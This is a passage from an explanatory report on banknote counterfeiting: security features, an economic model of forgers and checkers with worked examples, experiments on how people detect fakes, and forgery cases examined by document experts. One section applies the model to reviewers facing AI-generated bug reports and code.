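| Professional | Offset press, stolen or specially made materials | $23.5 million |
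| State-sponsored | The same printing process as the real notes | $1.4 million |

No single feature stops all five. The committee rated a watermark as a strong deterrent to hobbyists and a weak one to professionals and governments, based on expert judgement, not measurement. The United States relied mainly on police work and diplomacy against large foreign printing operations. Seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, after the Secret Service helped shut down printers in Colombia. The council considered this a success, and it probably was, although seizures would also fall if the police were finding less.

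### Copiers that refuse

Central banks also tried to prevent copying. From the 1980s, Canadian notes carried two hidden marks, one to stop commercial photocopiers from copying them and another to stop most home printers and scanners. The marks did little at first because few machines could detect them.

By 2006, commercial colour copiers recognised several major currencies under an international agreement, and some scanners and image-editing programs did too. A group of 27 central banks worked together on such systems, which block copying before a fake exists and don't depend on a cashier's attention.

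Copy blocking is also fairly easy to get round. The National Research Council thought that simple copy protection might deter an opportunist, but that a determined criminal would find instructions online for disabling it. The committee also warned that a badly designed block could interfere with normal use of the equipment. In Canada, inkjet printers still produced the vast majority of counterfeits in 2007, so blocking had clearly not stopped counterfeiters from using them. It may have discouraged people who would have tried once out of curiosity, but there is no way to count them.

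### The supernote

Every feature described so far depends on the forger lacking something the central bank has. That condition failed with the "supernote", a very good copy of the US $100 bill. Its makers used the same kind of engraved plates and heavy presses as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, and reproduced nearly all the security features. The US government attributes it to North Korea. Press reports cited by the council estimate that more than $45 million in supernotes were passed between 1989 and 2005.

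Quercioli and Smith state that banks cannot detect the counterfeit known as the supernote. The National Research Council, which had access to Secret Service data and staff, makes the weaker claim that supernotes would fool most cash handlers and some machines, but that the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service can still identify them. The first person to notice a supernote was an experienced cash handler who thought it felt wrong.

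Supernotes made up only $1.4 million of the $56.2 million in fakes passed in the United States in 2005, but $3.9 million of the $4.8 million passed abroad, or 82%. Foreign cash handlers generally examine dollars more carefully than Americans do, which probably kept out most of the lower-quality fakes and left mainly those that careful examination could not catch.

### The latest figures

Early results from Britain's polymer notes looked even better than Canada's. Central Banking's *Polymer banknotes caused sharp fall in UK counterfeits* reported fewer than five fakes a month, down from over 1,000 when the same denominations were on paper. By 2024, counterfeits of all Bank of England notes had fallen to 99,000 a year, the lowest in more than three decades, according to the retailers' association Bira (2026).

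In 2025 the number of counterfeits doubled to about 200,000, which is still only about 41 for every million genuine notes. Old designs cannot explain the rise, because polymer had replaced paper by then. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* attributes the long decline since 2019 to several causes, including polymer, police action and the move to electronic payments. The National Crime Agency's *Counterfeit currency* still regards offset printing as a more serious threat than digital printing, because skilled printers can use it to produce good notes quickly.

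The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 fakes were withdrawn from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024, or 14 per million genuine notes. Most had no security features or only very poor imitations of them. Anyone who felt or tilted these notes could have noticed, so many people who accepted them presumably did neither.

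## Why does checking cost more as forging gets cheaper?

Checking takes more effort because cheaper tools let forgers make better fakes. In Quercioli and Smith's mathematical model of this, a fall in the cost of forging can have the same effect on how hard people check, and on how many fakes circulate, as a rise in the cost of checking.

### Forgers and checkers

In the model, forgers decide whether to make fakes and how good to make them, and everyone else decides how carefully to examine a note before accepting it.

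Let q be the quality of a fake, meaning how hard it is to spot, and c(q) what a forger pays to produce his notes at that quality. Let e be the effort someone spends on checking a note, counted in dollars, and v the resulting catch rate. The link between them is

e = q · χ(v)

The function χ gives the effort needed to reach a catch rate of v against fakes of quality 1. It gets steeper as v rises because each further gain in the catch rate takes more work than the last. Multiplying χ by the quality q means that catching the same share of fakes takes twice the effort when they are twice as good.

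A forger tries to spend x notes with a face value of Δ dollars each. If the police seize none of them first, a share 1 − v gets past the people he hands them to. He also expects a penalty ℓ, because the paper assumes that the law catches up with every forger eventually. His profit is

(1 − v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ

Anyone can take up forging, so new forgers enter as long as it is profitable. As fakes become more common, people become more careful, until forging no longer makes a profit. Each forger also chooses the quality of his fakes. A better fake costs more to make but fools more people, so he improves it until further improvement would cost more than it brings in.

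The person receiving a note loses its value only if it is fake, he misses it and the next person catches it. Writing κ for the share of fakes in circulation and δ for the chance that the next person or bank catches one, he picks the effort that minimises

e + κ(1 − v)δΔ

Because of δ, a person checks his money more carefully when others do. If nobody else checked, a fake would buy as much as a real note, and he would have no reason to look for one. The more carefully others check, the more likely they are to refuse a fake he has accepted. People in the model never knowingly pass on a fake.

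At the best level of effort, one more dollar spent on checking saves one dollar of expected losses. This gives

κ = qχ′(v) / (δΔ)

where χ′(v) is the slope of χ at v. It may seem odd to work out the share of fakes last. But the forgers' two conditions already settle q and v, and therefore e. The share of fakes must then be just high enough to make that much effort worthwhile. If it were lower, people would relax and forging would pay again.

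### A $20 note and a $100 note

Suppose that c(q) = q² and χ(v) = v², that each forger makes 2 notes and that the penalty is 10. For a $20 note, zero profit means

40(1 − v) = q² + 10

Since v is the square root of e/q, raising quality q lowers v at a rate of v/(2q). The forger's marginal gain from this is 40 · v/(2q), and the marginal cost is 2q. The forger chooses the q at which these are equal, so q² = 10v. Substituting this into the first equation gives 40 − 40v = 10v + 10, so v = 0.60. Quality is then the square root of 6, or 2.45, and effort is 2.45 × 0.36 = 0.88.

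For a note of any value Δ, the same steps give a catch rate of v = 0.8(1 − 5/Δ). For a $100 note, the catch rate is 0.76, quality is 6.16 and effort is 3.56. Forgers make a better fake of the larger note, and people examine it about four times as hard as the smaller one. Nobody forges notes of $5 or less, because two of them cannot cover the penalty. The catch rate never reaches 80%, however valuable the note.

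The share of fakes also depends on the banks. In the paper's example, a quarter of notes go to a bank next, and the bank catches 80% of fakes. With those values, 23% of $20 notes and 12% of $100 notes would be fake. In reality, about one in 10,000 dollar notes is fake, so the example is useful only for showing how the quantities are related.

### Cutting the cost of forging to a quarter

Now let new equipment reduce the forger's cost to c(q) = q²/4. The two conditions for the $20 note become

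40(1 − v) = q²/4 + 10 and q²/4 = 10v

These are the old equations with q²/4 in place of q². The catch rate is therefore still 0.60, and the forger still spends $6 on quality. That $6 now equals q²/4 rather than q², so quality doubles from 2.45 to 4.90. Effort and the share of fakes are both proportional to q when v is fixed, so they double too.

Suppose the central bank then halves the effort that checking takes, so that χ(v) = v²/2. The forger's choice of quality doesn't change, because an improvement of, say, 1% still lowers the catch rate by the same amount. Quality stays at 4.90 and the catch rate at 0.60, while people's effort falls by half, back to 0.88. The slope χ′(v) also halves, so the share of fakes returns to its old level.

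| $20 note | At first | Forging costs a quarter | Checking then costs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quality of fakes | 2.45 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Effort per note | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Share of fakes | 23% | 45% | 23% |

The same is true of the $100 note. If forging costs fall to a quarter, a forger can only double the quality of the fakes, because quality gets more expensive as it rises. Halving the cost of checking is therefore enough to offset the fall.

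Both results are special cases of the paper's Theorem 2, which covers a wide range of cost functions. When forging gets cheaper, quality, effort and the share of fakes rise. When checking gets cheaper, effort and the share of fakes fall. Under the theorem, cheaper checking also raises the catch rate and lowers quality, but here the cost of checking falls by the same proportion at every level, a borderline case in which both stay the same.

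The catch rate can fall when forging gets cheaper if the new technology cuts the cost of high-quality forgeries the most. For example, if the cost of forging falls from q³ to q², the catch rate for the $20 note drops from 0.64 to 0.60, even though people check harder.

The catch rate can also fall when fakes become less common. According to Theorem 2, a heavier penalty reduces the effort people put into checking, the catch rate and the share of fakes. In the example, doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the catch rate for the $20 note from 60% to 40%, but the share of fakes also falls, from 23% to 16%. Fewer people take up forging, so everyone else can be less careful.

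### How well this fits money

One test of the model comes from the fakes that nobody catches until commercial banks return them to the Federal Reserve. Their share of all fakes found is larger for the $1 note than for the $5 and keeps falling up to the $50, even though fakes of small notes are the worst made. The model can explain this because hardly anyone examines a $1 note. The share rises again at $100, which Quercioli and Smith attribute to bank tellers missing the best fakes.

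The model also implies that fakes become rare among the most valuable notes, which people check hardest. Consistent with this, the rate of passed fakes for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200 note. If digital printing lowered the catch rate, the model also fits the fall in the share of counterfeits that American police seized.

Fung and Shao (2011), in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, get different results from a model in which sellers can stay out of the market if they expect too many fakes. When checking becomes more expensive, sellers only take part if more of the buyers have genuine money, so costlier checking goes with a smaller share of fakes. In one version, making notes harder to forge even increases counterfeiting. Canada's colour notes count against that result. But the option of staying out is realistic, as the Canadian shops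 that refused $100 notes showed, whereas people in Quercioli and Smith's model accept any note that passes inspection.

### When bad work carries no penalty

Quercioli and Smith wrote about money, so applying their model to AI is an extrapolation. Here the note stands for a piece of work, such as a report or a change to a program. The forger stands for someone who submits bad work made with AI, and Δ is what he gains if a reviewer accepts it.

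The assumption about the penalty is the first to look doubtful. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes what happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project paid up to $10,000 for reports of security flaws, and people began sending in plausible reports that AI had invented. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. He tried banning the senders, but they could open a new account the next day.

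Removing the penalty from the $20 example raises effort from 0.88 to 1.81 and the share of fakes from 23% to 28%. It also makes forging worthwhile for any reward, so even a small one attracts bad work. Curl ended its payments in early 2026, which amounts to reducing Δ when ℓ can't be raised. A few days later, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference. Some people may have wanted the credit for finding a flaw, and others apparently believed what the AI had told them.

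### When quality is almost free

A forger pays for every improvement, and only that expense stops him from making a perfect copy. Someone who submits AI work spends very little on polish, because the developer bears the cost of improving the model once and every user gets the improvement with the next release. If the developer trains the model on reviewers' verdicts, the reviewers' work also contributes to the improvement.

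The formulas break down if the cost of quality falls far enough. In the $20 example, once forging costs less than about a twentieth of its original price, the share of fakes would have to exceed 100% for people to check carefully enough to wipe out the forgers' profits. People would presumably stop accepting the note instead. The equivalent for a reviewer is to stop accepting submissions or stop reading them.

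Another, more hopeful difference is that AI work can improve by becoming correct, while a better forgery in the model is only harder to catch and still worthless. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that the junk had gone and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, slightly better than in 2024. Many of the others described real bugs that did not threaten security. Nearly all the senders were using AI.

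His workload still grew, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If about 4% of reports were real vulnerabilities before and 15% are now, then for every 96 reports he once had to rule out, he now has 170. Each takes time, and a polished one probably takes longer. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

### When someone else bears the loss

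People check banknotes because they lose money if they accept a fake. Stenberg has a similar reason to be careful, since a flaw in curl would damage his own project. Many reviewers have no such incentive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that when reviewers have too much to check and approve work without really examining it, third parties bear the consequences of their errors. If a reviewer loses nothing by missing an error, the model's formula puts the best level of effort at zero.

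Later checks may also make reviewers less careful, although they have the opposite effect on people who handle money. A shopkeeper is more careful if he knows the bank will examine his notes, because the bank will confiscate the fakes. A programmer who knows that a colleague will test the code afterwards may be less careful, because the colleague will fix whatever he misses. Adding a second reviewer could therefore reduce the first reviewer's effort, unless somebody traces errors back to the person who approved them.

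The evidence on reviewers' effort is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024, for both AI-written and other code. This suggests that reviewers were paying less attention, though AI reviewers may have been making some of the comments that people used to make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. When it compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-made drew more comments and waited longer for review, which is consistent with reviewers being more careful with them. But the company kept up with the volume by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval.

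*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts more generally that, as the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result, organisations will come under pressure to use the work unchecked.

### When reviewers run out of time

Quercioli and Smith assume people can put as much effort into checking as they find worthwhile. That is reasonable for banknotes, since they estimate the marginal cost of checking a $100 bill at no more than about a quarter of a cent. But reviewing a scientific paper takes hours, and few people can do it.

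In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models readers who share a fixed amount of time. They decide whether to ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked based on the author's reputation, meaning the chance that the author's papers are correct. With one set of Kuhle's sample values, readers check authors whose papers are right between 35% and 82% of the time, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. If writing a paper then takes a quarter of the effort, more papers arrive and the range shrinks to between 59% and 70%. Halving the time needed for a check widens it only to between 51% and 74%. Restoring the original range requires cutting that time to a quarter, whereas halving was enough for the banknote.

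Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, expects reviewers to withdraw as well. They volunteer more time when they expect their work to establish something valuable. When papers are easier to produce, weak researchers can more easily imitate ambitious projects, so more of the reviewers' time goes to weaker work. Past a certain point, reviewers stop increasing the time they offer and may reduce it, even if the editor assigns papers as well as possible. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. However, invitations more than doubled over that period, so total acceptances probably didn't fall. The acceptance rate also began falling well before AI could write a convincing paper.

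AI can also help with the checking. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) works out that this would shorten the wait for a review only if the time saved exceeded the extra human work from additional submissions. Marginal papers with no technical error are particularly hard to screen out automatically.

### When checkers reject good work

People in Quercioli and Smith's model never mistake a real note for a fake, so the only downside of being more careful is the extra effort. This is only roughly true for actual banknotes, and even a small false-alarm rate matters when fakes are rare. If one note in 10,000 is fake and a cashier wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones, she turns away about 100 good notes for each fake she could catch.

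Mistaken rejections are a much bigger problem for AI work, because no feature like a security thread separates good work from bad. A reviewer who distrusts polished writing will reject some people who simply write well. *Flow-by-Flow* cites older AI detectors that misclassified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers. Since reviewers can't reliably tell who used AI, they have to treat every submission as possibly AI-made, so even work that a person wrote alone takes more effort to check.

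Falling back on reputation disadvantages lesser-known researchers. Kuhle cites an experiment in which referees judged the same paper under different authors' names. Of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only his junior co-author's.

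## How well do people check banknotes that have good security features?

People who know that some of the notes in front of them are fake usually catch between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the fakes. People probably catch far fewer in everyday life, because most never check their notes and counterfeits are very rare in circulation.

### Asking people to find the fakes

The largest experiment took place in the Netherlands and Germany in 2014 and 2015. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) describes how 250 consumers and 261 shop cashiers each sorted 200 euro notes, including 20 counterfeits from circulation. Participants knew that every stack of 40 notes contained at least one fake, and they had no time limit. Consumers caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 8.3% of the genuine notes. Cashiers caught 88% and wrongly rejected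 4.8%.

The two central banks behind the experiment wanted to know whether fakes stand out more among clean notes, since replacing dirty ones is expensive. They made half the sets clean and the other half about twice as soiled. Cashiers with clean sets found almost one more fake out of 20, but false alarms also rose, by 1.5 percentage points across all participants. Clean notes made people more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from genuine notes. People rejected 14.7% of genuine notes that looked brand new, compared with 6.5% of genuine notes overall. This suspicion makes some sense, since a fake fresh from the printer also looks new.

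Canadians had done slightly worse in an earlier study by Klein, Gadbois and Christie, commissioned by the Bank of Canada and published in 2004. Participants saw one note at a time for up to seven seconds and judged correctly about 80% of the time. Members of the public caught 69% of the fakes. The researchers also tested the security features separately. The best was the Optical Security Device, a colour-changing foil patch, and the worst was a hidden number. The portrait, the three shiny maple leaves and the tiny printing came in between.

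### Sight, touch and time

Klein and his colleagues put some notes in plastic sleeves, so that people could see but not feel them, and hid others behind a screen, so that people could only feel them. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) reports that participants scored 87% by sight, 74% by touch and 92% with both.

The 2020 paper also reports two new experiments with euro notes. In the first, 63 members of the Dutch public and 14 counterfeit specialists from the central bank looked at pictures of 60 notes on a screen. Twenty of the notes were fakes that had each fooled at least one person in real life. Most were made on a copier, sometimes with imitation foil stuck on. Each picture appeared for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In the second experiment, 30 members of the public and 10 specialists handled the notes themselves, either blindfolded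 or with their eyes open.

The table gives the public's d-prime, which measures how well people can tell counterfeit notes from genuine ones. The last two columns convert it into percentages for a hypothetical checker who is as likely to accept a counterfeit as to reject a genuine note.

| What the public could do | D-prime | Fakes caught | Genuine notes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a picture for half a second | 0.86 | 67% | 33% |
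| Feel the note for about a second | 0.58 | 61% | 39% |
| See and feel it for about a second | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| See and feel it for up to ten seconds | 2.4 | 88% | 12% |

The researchers considered a d-prime of 1.25 reasonably good, and the public scored below this when using sight or touch alone. This contradicts the common belief that people can always feel a fake, according to *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020), a summary of the results by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank.

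Most participants thought they were guessing when a picture of a banknote appeared for only half a second, but they did clearly better than chance. Looking at the picture for longer made no reliable difference, even for the specialists, who did much better than the public throughout. Extra time helped only when people held the note.

The screen test probably underestimates what people can do by sight. Participants couldn't tilt the notes or hold them up to the light, so they had to rely on the printed image, the part a forger can copy most easily. The large improvement when they handled the notes may therefore have come as much from seeing a real note as from feeling it. In the Canadian study, where people looked at real notes in sleeves, adding touch raised the score by only five percentage points.

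### Where people look

Even an obvious flaw doesn't help people spot a counterfeit if they look at a different part of the note. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, Raymond and Jones (2019) showed 26 British adults a series of 35 five-pound notes, two of them counterfeit, and tracked their eye movements. Participants had to judge each note as quickly as possible, without touching it. They rejected 65% of the fakes and 14.5% of the genuine notes, and three people missed both fakes.

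The main visible security feature was a silver foil hologram with a changing image. The fakes had a piece of foil in the same place, but its image was less detailed and didn't change or reflect coloured light. The difference was obvious when the researchers put a fake and a genuine note side by side. But participants saw only one note at a time, and fewer than a third of their glances landed on the hologram. About half of their first glances went to the Queen's portrait, which the forgers had copied well.

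People who directed more of their glances at the hologram, and fewer at the printed value, were better at spotting fakes (the correlation was 0.56). Looking at the hologram may not be the cause, because people who know more about banknotes might both look at it more and spot fakes better. After seeing their first fake, participants turned to the hologram sooner, which suggests that experience can change where people look.

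### What training adds

In a Dutch experiment, members of the public caught 88% of fakes without training and 96% after using a CD-ROM about the security features (Jonker, Scholten and colleagues, *Counterfeit or genuine*, 2006). Experienced cash handlers caught 98% without training.

However, the conditions were favourable, because a third of the notes were fake, participants had up to 15 seconds for each one, and they learned their scores after every round. In the first round, before any feedback, untrained consumers caught 83% of the fakes. Over the whole experiment, consumers also rejected 14% of the genuine notes, considerably more than in the later Dutch and German experiment, where only a tenth of the notes were fake.

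Practice also helped in that later experiment, where people caught a considerably larger share of the fakes in the last stack of notes than in the first. A cashier gets little such practice at work, because she may handle tens of thousands of notes before seeing a fake.

### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments were looking for fakes because they had been asked to. *Knowledge and appreciation of euro banknotes in the Netherlands* (van Marwijk, Tollenaar and Verhulst, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 Dutch people. In their private lives, 55% said they had never checked a banknote, and another 22% said they had not done so in the past year.

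They also knew little about the features. Asked how to tell whether a euro note is genuine, 69% mentioned the watermark, but only 38% mentioned the hologram and 2% the green number that changes colour. Only 6% knew that the watermark on the €50 note shows Europa, a figure from Greek mythology, and 83% could not describe it at all. If they held a note up to the light, most could see whether it had a watermark, but not whether it was the right one.

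The most common reason people gave for not checking was that they trusted the person who gave them the note (45%). Another 14% said they didn't know how to check. Trust has since risen slightly, to an average of 8.0 out of 10, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *The Dutch support cash regardless of whether they use it* (2025). People also get less practice, since 61% now rarely or never use cash in shops.

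Cashiers have more practice but little time. An internal study by the Dutch central bank, which the 2020 paper cites, found that most cashiers decide within three seconds whether to accept a note, without using a device. Two researchers posing as customers paid in 30 shops with genuine notes they had altered to look suspicious. About half of the retailers checked notes with their fingertips.

Three seconds should be enough to catch many fakes, since members of the public did well after holding a note for little more than a second. The bigger difference from everyday life is probably that they were expecting fakes. Some very poor fakes succeed when people aren't expecting them. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Decline in counterfeit euro banknotes in the Netherlands continues* attributes the peaks in Dutch counterfeiting in 2022 and 2024 mainly to a few scams that used very low-quality notes.

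### When fakes are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The 2020 paper describes work by Wolfe and Van Wert, who asked people to search for a target among other objects. People missed the target more than four times as often when it appeared in 1% of trials as when it appeared in 50%.

One likely reason is that people who rarely find anything wrong stop looking sooner. In the Dutch screen test, people took an average of 1.93 seconds to accept a genuine note and 1.67 seconds to reject a fake. They could reject a note as soon as they saw a flaw, but had to check the rest of it before accepting it. People who expect to find no flaws may cut that check short.

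People may also want stronger evidence before they reject a note. The consumers who sorted 200 notes rejected one in twelve of the genuine ones. Only about 14 euro notes per million are fake, so a shopkeeper who was equally suspicious would turn away roughly 7,500 good notes for every fake she caught, and she would lose customers.

Suppose a checker will reject only one genuine note in a thousand. If she is otherwise as good as the consumers, whose average results correspond to a d-prime of about 2.2, her catch rate falls from 79% to about 18%. If she is as good as the cashiers, it falls from 88% to about 40%. These are rough estimates, because the formula is least reliable for very small false-alarm rates. But they show how a checker could miss most of the counterfeits she would catch in the laboratory, even if her eyesight and knowledge were no worse.

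Nobody has measured the prevalence effect at the real rate of counterfeiting, since a participant would have to examine about 70,000 notes to see one fake. The Bank of Canada's tests used 20% fakes, which Firth and Balodis describe in *Designing better banknotes* as the lowest share that still gave statistically useful results. Applying the effect to money therefore means extrapolating from other visual tasks, though banknotes are probably not an exception.

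### Warnings and pink frames

If people miss fakes because they don't expect any, a warning might help. In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021) tested this online with 422 Dutch people, who saw pictures of notes for one second each. In every round, half the notes were fake, with a forged hologram or green number. But the researchers told participants to expect a third, a half or two-thirds fakes, depending on the round.

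People caught more fakes when they expected more, but they also rejected more genuine notes. Their ability to tell the two apart did not change significantly, so the warning seems mainly to have made them more willing to reject notes. That shift was small and fell just short of statistical significance, but it was clearer when the researchers repeated the experiment with 66 students, who could look for as long as they liked. The students were also worse at telling fakes from genuine notes when they expected few fakes, so a warning may help people tell them apart when they have time to look.

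It is less clear how long the effect of a warning would last. The 2021 paper cites an experiment by Lau and Huang in which people's errors depended on how common the targets actually were, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Other studies have found that expectations matter too. If experience matters more than expectations, a cashier who has just heard about a batch of fakes may become less careful again after a few hundred good notes, which is a reason to occasionally plant a harmless fake.

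The researchers also tried to direct people's attention by printing a pink frame around the hologram or the green number on some of the notes. People caught more fakes when the frame surrounded the forged feature than when it surrounded the genuine one, but the effect was small. A central bank can't know which feature a forger will get wrong, so it would have to frame them all, and the experiment didn't test that. A frame also doesn't show people what a genuine hologram looks like.

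### Features that nobody uses

The Bank of Canada told cashiers in a leaflet that security features "are effective only if people actually use them" and that otherwise even fairly poor counterfeits will pass. Suppose one person in ten checks the notes they receive and catches 79% of the fakes. A fake then has about an 8% chance of being caught each time it changes hands. A better feature that raised the checkers' catch rate to 95% would increase that chance to only 9.5%, while persuading one more person in ten to use the existing features would double it from 8% to about 16%.

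A currency can work with such a low detection rate because notes pass through many hands. If each recipient had an independent 8% chance of spotting a fake, recipients would catch more than half of all fakes within ten payments. In practice, the best fakes would last longer, because a fake that fools one careful person is likely to fool the next.

The ideal security feature would attract attention without anyone having to look for it. The feel of the paper may already do this to some extent. In the 2023 survey, 16% of the people who had checked a note said they did so because the paper felt strange. People in the experiments were poor at identifying fakes by touch alone, but a strange feel could still prompt someone to look closely. Firth and Balodis set aside a category for features that people notice quickly and unintentionally, but had no experimental data showing which features belonged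 in it.

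## How do document examiners work when a forgery looks right?

Document examiners compare a suspect document with exemplars, specimens known to be genuine, and look at the habits of the writer's hand as well as the shapes of the letters. They also check the ink, paper and printing for anything that did not exist at the claimed date. An examiner may spend weeks on one letter, whereas a cashier judges a banknote in about three seconds. Even so, respected examiners have accepted forgeries.

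### Osborn's method

In *Questioned Documents* (1910), the American examiner Albert Osborn set out much of this method for lawyers. He accepted that the best forgeries were work "which no one can detect", but thought that most forgers fell well short of that. They often concentrate so hard on one part of a forgery that they neglect another, which gives an examiner good reason to look at everything.

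Examiners start with exemplars, which are samples of a person's genuine writing. They prefer to have several, because nobody writes a word the same way twice and they need to know how much the person's writing varies. In 1910 some American courts still refused to admit genuine writing solely for comparison. Osborn complained of trials in which elderly witnesses who had seen someone write many years earlier swore from memory that a document was genuine, while others swore that it was not.

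Letter shapes are the easiest thing to copy, since the forger can see them, while the movement that produced them is harder. Writing is a practised action that people perform without thinking, and their movements show in the speed of the line, the pressure of the pen and the places where the pen leaves the paper. A forger who slowly draws another person's letters tends to produce hesitant lines, but if he speeds up, his own habits start to return.

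Materials can rule out a date. Time's May 1983 article *Hitler's Forged Diaries* gives some of the dates that specialists use. Wood-pulp paper became common by about 1860, and Americans did not use fibre-tipped pens much until 1964. Specialists also keep catalogues of watermarks, which they can trace to the manufacturer. The US Postal Inspection Service's *Handwriting Analysis* also lists indentations, the grooves that a pen leaves in the sheet underneath, among the things its laboratory examines. They could show, for example, that someone wrote a letter dated March on top of one dated June.

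These tests are much better at disproving a date than at confirming one. A letter dated 1940 can't be genuine if its paper was made in 1960, but finding that the paper is old enough is only weak evidence for the date, because a forger can buy old paper.

### The Howard Hughes letters

In 1971 the novelist Clifford Irving told the publisher McGraw-Hill that Howard Hughes, a reclusive tycoon, had asked for help writing his autobiography. Irving forged letters from Hughes as evidence and got a contract worth $750,000. He also told McGraw-Hill that they could not meet Hughes, because Hughes might withdraw if there were any publicity.

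McGraw-Hill hired the New York firm of Osborn's descendants to check the handwriting. According to Time's *Rashomon, Starring Howard Hughes*, the known samples of Hughes's handwriting included a signature he gave at a police station in 1936, a 1938 pilot's log, a wartime security clearance and a 1970 letter. The firm called the evidence that one person had written everything "irresistible, unanswerable and overwhelming". In February 1972, Time's *The Fabulous Hoax of Clifford Irving* reported that the firm had issued a revised report casting doubt on the documents.

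Nothing suggests that these exemplars were false, so the mistake seems to have been in the comparison. Testing the paper and ink would probably not have helped, because Irving's letters were supposed to be recent, and a genuine recent letter would also be on modern paper. The examiners therefore had to rely on resemblance, which Irving had worked to produce.

The amount of writing counted in Irving's favour at first. Before the exposure, *Time* pointed out that a complete hoax would have required him to forge a whole body of documents, including a nine-page letter and extensive notes in the manuscript's margins. But the blog post *Famous Forgery Case* (2011) explains that the quantity later gave him away. An examiner from the Postal Inspection Service told a grand jury that Hughes had not written the documents. Examiners can often tell that the supposed writer did not write a document without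 being able to identify the forger, whose habits get lost in the imitation. Irving, however, had written so many pages that he could not keep up the disguise, and his own habits showed through. The postal examiners may also have had an easier task because by then they had a suspect's handwriting to compare.

Irving's manuscript also contained a lot of accurate information, even though it was fake. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), a member of the team at Life magazine, which had bought the right to print extracts, recalled that whatever they could check matched the facts. The team later learned that Irving had taken those facts from Life's own files. He had also used an unpublished manuscript by James Phelan, a writer working with a former Hughes associate. Phelan told Time that he had believed in the autobiography until recently, and that the handwriting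 firm's verdict had kept him from suspecting that Irving had used his work.

### The Hitler diaries

Konrad Kujau, who dealt in Nazi memorabilia in Stuttgart, forged sixty volumes of diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler. The German magazine Stern paid 9.3 million marks for them in the early 1980s. Kujau copied much of the text from books and newspapers, and by his own account once wrote a volume in three hours.

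Stern wanted to keep its discovery secret, so it showed outside experts only loose pages. Henke writes in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that two Stern journalists approached him in April 1982 at the West German Federal Archives, where he was responsible for the Nazi party's records. Nothing on the pages showed which office they had come from, so he could not check them against other records. He recommended handwriting and scientific tests instead.

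The magazine consulted a Swiss expert and an American one, Ordway Hilton, who could not read German. The handwriting samples it gave them for comparison came from the collection of its own reporter, Gerd Heidemann, and Kujau had forged those too. Hilton said there was no question that the same person had written both of the documents he saw, and he was apparently right, but that person was Kujau, not Hitler.

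The same thing had already happened to Fritz Stiefel, a collector Kujau had supplied for years. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* reports that Stiefel compared the first diary with his other Hitler manuscripts and the diary was declared genuine. An exemplar is useful only if it reached the examiner by a route the forger could not influence.

Contaminated exemplars explain only part of the failure. The Federal Archives had also sent some of the sheets to a state police laboratory, along with real Hitler autographs from their own holdings. In May 1982 the police concluded that the sheets seemed to be in Hitler's handwriting. Henke called the imitation a masterpiece.

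Some specialists did reject the handwriting when the diaries became public. The autograph dealer Charles Hamilton told Time that the writing was too smooth and consistent. Hitler dug his pen into the paper to make a point, and his writing fell at the end of a sentence, which Hamilton did not see in the photocopies. But the British historian David Irving (no relation to Clifford), who had called the diaries fakes, began to change his mind, partly because the writing in the later volumes sloped downwards, as he expected from Hitler's illness.

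The evidence from the materials was much harder to dispute. In March 1983, an expert at the federal criminal police told Henke that at least one of the sheets might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted a second opinion from a paper chemist, but Stern announced the diaries on 22 April without waiting for it. By then the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had vouched for them, after hearing incorrectly that chemical tests had dated the paper to before the war.

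Paper whiteners are easy to detect. *The Pursuit of Fakery*, an article about the document dealer Kenneth Rendell, explains that the diaries' pages glowed under ultraviolet light, as paper often does if it contains the whiteners that manufacturers have used since the mid-1950s. The diaries were dated 1934, 1941 and 1943. Government laboratories also found that the ink and binding were too recent, and on 6 May the Archives announced that the diaries were forgeries.

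Henke and a colleague had meanwhile checked the text separately, so as not to influence each other. One entry mentioned a law that never existed. In another, from 1937, Hitler received congratulations on his fiftieth anniversary of joining the army, although he was only 48. He had actually sent that message to a general. Many of the errors matched mistakes in a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches and in the Nazi party newspaper. These matches were more damaging than the errors alone, because a real diarist can also get facts wrong. Kujau had put his effort into the handwriting and neglected the paper and the history, as Osborn would have expected.

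### Mark Hofmann's ink

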